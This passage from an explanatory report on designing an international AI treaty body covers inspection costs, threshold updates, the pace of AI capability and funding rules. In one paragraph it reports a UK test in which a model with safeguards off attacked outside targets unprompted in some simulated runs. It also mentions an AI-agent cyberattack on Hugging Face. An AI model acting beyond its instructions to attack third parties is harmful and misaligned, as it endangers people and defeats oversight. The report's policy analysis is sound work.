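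They could also circulate a proposal to change a technical threshold, which would pass if no party objected. Scher and colleagues would let the Director-General change some thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This only works if governments trust the technical staff's judgement for a month. The Council can also recall the Director-General, who might therefore hesitate to use this power against a Council member.

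Two officials could maintain a list of people to call about incidents, which would be useful and cheap. Answering calls at any hour would require about five people to staff one post, if each works 220 eight-hour days a year. The draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. The organisers of the September declaration pointed to a July 2026 cyberattack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next meeting after the attack at which the Convention's parties could take decisions was in November.

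Protecting secrets would be new work for an office like the support unit, which mostly handles papers for circulation. Under the draft treaty, developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above the lower threshold. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building, and the treaty body would log access to the data. But the body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which companies in other countries might find hard to accept. It would also need vetted staff and secure premises, which are a large expense for the OPCW.

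If a dispute arose, the Convention's two officials could forward letters and arrange a meeting. The Executive Council in the draft treaty could order extra monitoring, require a country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows countries to sabotage or bomb facilities to prevent superintelligence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A false accusation could therefore have terrible consequences, which is perhaps the strongest reason to give the treaty body its own investigators. Without them, governments could act on intelligence that nobody else had checked.

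### What would inspections cost?

None of the proposals includes a budget, but a rough estimate is possible. The following example covers only large sites:

- The treaty covers 100 data centres, each with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent.
- Five inspectors visit each site four times a year, for five days including travel.
- The United States and China each receive the maximum of 20 challenge inspections a year, by ten inspectors for seven days.
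- An inspector spends 100 days a year on missions and the rest on preparation, reports and training.
- Each inspector costs 310,000 dollars a year, the average for a post in the Convention's support unit, plus 4,000 dollars in travel per mission.

| | Calculation | Inspector-days | Inspectors | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | 100 × 4 × 5 × 5 | 10,000 | 100 | $39.0 million |
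| Challenge inspections | 40 × 10 × 7 | 2,800 | 28 | $10.3 million |
| Total | | 12,800 | 128 | $49.3 million |

The total is about 36 times the Convention's bills of 1.36 million dollars for 2025. If the support unit's two officials did nothing but inspect, they could cover 200 of the 12,800 inspector-days.

Quarterly visits would also fall short of the continuous checks that Scher and colleagues want. They mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The same arrangement at 100 data centres would take 200 inspectors and cost 62 million dollars. Keeping two inspectors at each centre day and night would take about 1,000 people and cost roughly 309 million dollars, or 227 times the Convention's bills. Reliable cameras and sensors could reduce that cost considerably.

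The cost depends most on the number of sites. With 1,000 data centres, routine visits alone would cost 390 million dollars. The estimates leave out headquarters staff, laboratories, model evaluations and verification hardware, so the real budget would be higher.

Still, inspections would cost little compared with the industry they cover. At 2025 prices, the 10,000 H100s at one of the smallest sites would cost about 310 million dollars, and a year of routine and challenge inspections at all 100 sites would cost about a sixth of that. Governments that wanted inspections could afford them, but it is much more doubtful that they would admit foreign inspectors.

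### How quickly would the treaty have to act?

AI changed a great deal between the Convention's review conferences of December 2021 and November 2026. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long.

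METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and did not consider its June 2026 results robust. The GPT-4 figure comes from a table that predates a March 2026 correction, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The tasks are also a limited sample, so a model that can complete a 16-hour task half the time cannot necessarily replace an employee for two days.

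Estimates of the pace also differ. METR found that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success in 80 per cent of attempts. The table shows how much task length would grow at each rate while governments waited for a decision.

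| Period | Length | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Growth if doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency threshold change in the draft treaty | 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Time between annual meetings | 1 year | 3 times | 8 times |
| New mandate on autonomous weapons | 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
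| Time between reviews in the draft treaty | 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| Time between the Convention's review conferences | 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

The last row is not a forecast. At the faster rate, task length would grow from 16 hours to about 260 working years, and something would probably slow the trend before then. But even if progress were much slower, a technical limit could be badly out of date after five years.

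Training thresholds have the same problem. According to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If this continued for five years, a developer could match a model trained at today's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, could do that in three days, whereas 10²⁴ operations would take them two years. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues still want the technical body to be able to adjust the limits at any time.

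The construction time in the table comes from Finke, who uses it to set the notice period for leaving a treaty. If a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to catch up, the members need to be able to respond before its data centre is ready. A four-month notice period is short for a treaty but not unusual, as more than a quarter of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had shorter ones.

On 24 November 2026, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported the UN chief's call for safeguards within a year, half the time the new mandate on autonomous weapons allows.

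Once states have agreed on a limit, a permanent technical staff could keep it up to date, provided the treaty allows the staff to act between conferences.

### The case for starting small

Rival states may refuse to create such a powerful body, but they might still sign a short treaty with a small office that could grow later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop from the existing network of AI security institutes and the AI summits. The agency would try out inspections only in its fifth phase. The paper points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the IAEA was founded.

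Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their treaty. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin sharing information. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of large training runs. Two officials could support most of this. Earlier arms treaties also left out what states could not yet check. The 1963 test ban, for example, allowed underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

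The weakness of this argument is that institutions can take too long to develop. The Convention went decades without a support unit, and thirteen years without inspections would be a very long time in AI. A thin treaty can also stay thin if every new task needs consensus, because the state that benefits most from weak oversight can then prevent the office from growing.

The treaty could also be so broad that it has little effect on frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's framework convention, open for signature since September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the jurisdictions in the study negotiated or signed the convention, which covers AI systems in general and contains no obligations specific to general-purpose models.

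By late 2026 several small arrangements existed that could form part of a larger system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces two of them, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026, which is quick by UN standards and shows that a light institution can give governments shared information.

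The Convention has no way of checking what happens inside an AI company. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, criticises the UN for concentrating on how countries use AI and neglecting the laboratories that produce it. He notes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine the laboratories' work.

National institutes do have such staff. The British and American institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies. In September 2026 the British institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked outside targets without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A treaty body would not need to repeat this work if its members trusted the results.

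That trust would be hard to establish, because China has little reason to rely on an American test of an American model, and the United States would presumably feel the same about a Chinese test of a Chinese model. Joint teams could help, but somebody would have to settle disagreements between them. National control also affects everyone else. Accascina describes how the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline worldwide, and two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it again.

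Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than a diplomat who reads its annual report. But a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and evaluators who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to criticise it.

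One alternative is a market of independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarises a February 2026 workshop on this idea. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that independent auditors could check compliance with limits on developing and deploying frontier AI. Governments could coordinate such checks without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests as a model the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering for countries to put into their own laws. Countries could, for example, require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent large numbers of chips.

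The arrangement between the United States and China has the most important members. In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on a "super intelligence" dialogue, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both measures resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues suggest. Neither lets one country check what the other reports, and political tension could easily interrupt them.

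An office of perhaps twenty people could connect some of these pieces by agreeing on common test methods with the national institutes, collecting incident reports, and briefing governments that have no institute of their own. This seems a realistic start, and more useful than another yearly conference. The office would not be enough for a treaty that limits training, because it would still get most of its evidence from the countries under scrutiny.

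The form of any larger institution is undecided. President Alexander Stubb of Finland would like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN, but is open to other forms so that nobody rejects the idea over its UN connection, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes that the G7 and G20 will take it up. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

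### Lessons for drafting a treaty

The Convention's troubles suggest several things that drafters could do differently, even if they begin with a small office.

**Funding.** Scher and colleagues propose that Executive Council members pay the whole regular budget, which at first means only the United States and China. If the two split the example budget of $49.3 million equally, each would owe almost $25 million. Either country could then stop the inspections by not paying, much as unpaid American contributions disrupted the OPCW in 2026.

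A fee on registered chips would spread the risk. If the 100 data centres in the example had 10,000 chips each, a fee of about 49 dollars per chip would cover the inspections, compared with a price of roughly 31,000 dollars for an H100 in 2025. Operators would pay the body directly, so it would not have to wait for national budgets. A government could still forbid its companies to pay, but it would have to do so openly.

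**Reserves.** The treaty body should hold a reserve at least as large as its largest contributor's yearly bill, which the OPCW and the Convention do not. With two equal contributors, that means at least half a year's budget. The body also needs permission to spend the reserve on inspections, whereas the Convention's Working Capital Fund cannot pay for meetings. The body could not send inspectors within 24 hours under a rule like the Convention's, which requires all the money to arrive 90 days in advance.

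**Voting on procedure.** The treaty could include rules of procedure that remain in force until the parties change them, so that meetings don't have to reconfirm them. A majority could decide on the chair, the agenda and when observers speak. In November 2026 alone, the Convention's parties lost some of their formal sessions because of Russia's objections on such points. If no candidate for the chair came forward, as nearly happened in 2025, the head of the secretariat could preside.

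Members could keep their veto on important matters such as training limits. The great powers would probably insist on this, and keeping the veto there would make majority votes on procedure easier to accept. The treaty would need to list the procedural questions, because states could otherwise argue that almost any question is substantive. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have sometimes used their veto to stop the Council from treating a question as procedural.

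**Extraordinary meetings.** The Convention requires a majority of the parties to agree before an amendment conference is held. An AI treaty could let the Director-General or any two members call a meeting within 48 hours. It could also make a meeting automatic when tests show that a model has crossed an agreed threshold, in line with the September declaration, so that no government would have to accuse another to get a discussion.

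Meeting often would be affordable. At the rates for the Convention's expert group on autonomous weapons, one week of meetings every month would cost about 1.4 million dollars a year, little more than the Convention's total bill for 2025. It would be harder to ensure that delegates can make decisions. Members would need permanent representatives close to the treaty body, with technical advisers and the authority to act without waiting weeks for instructions.
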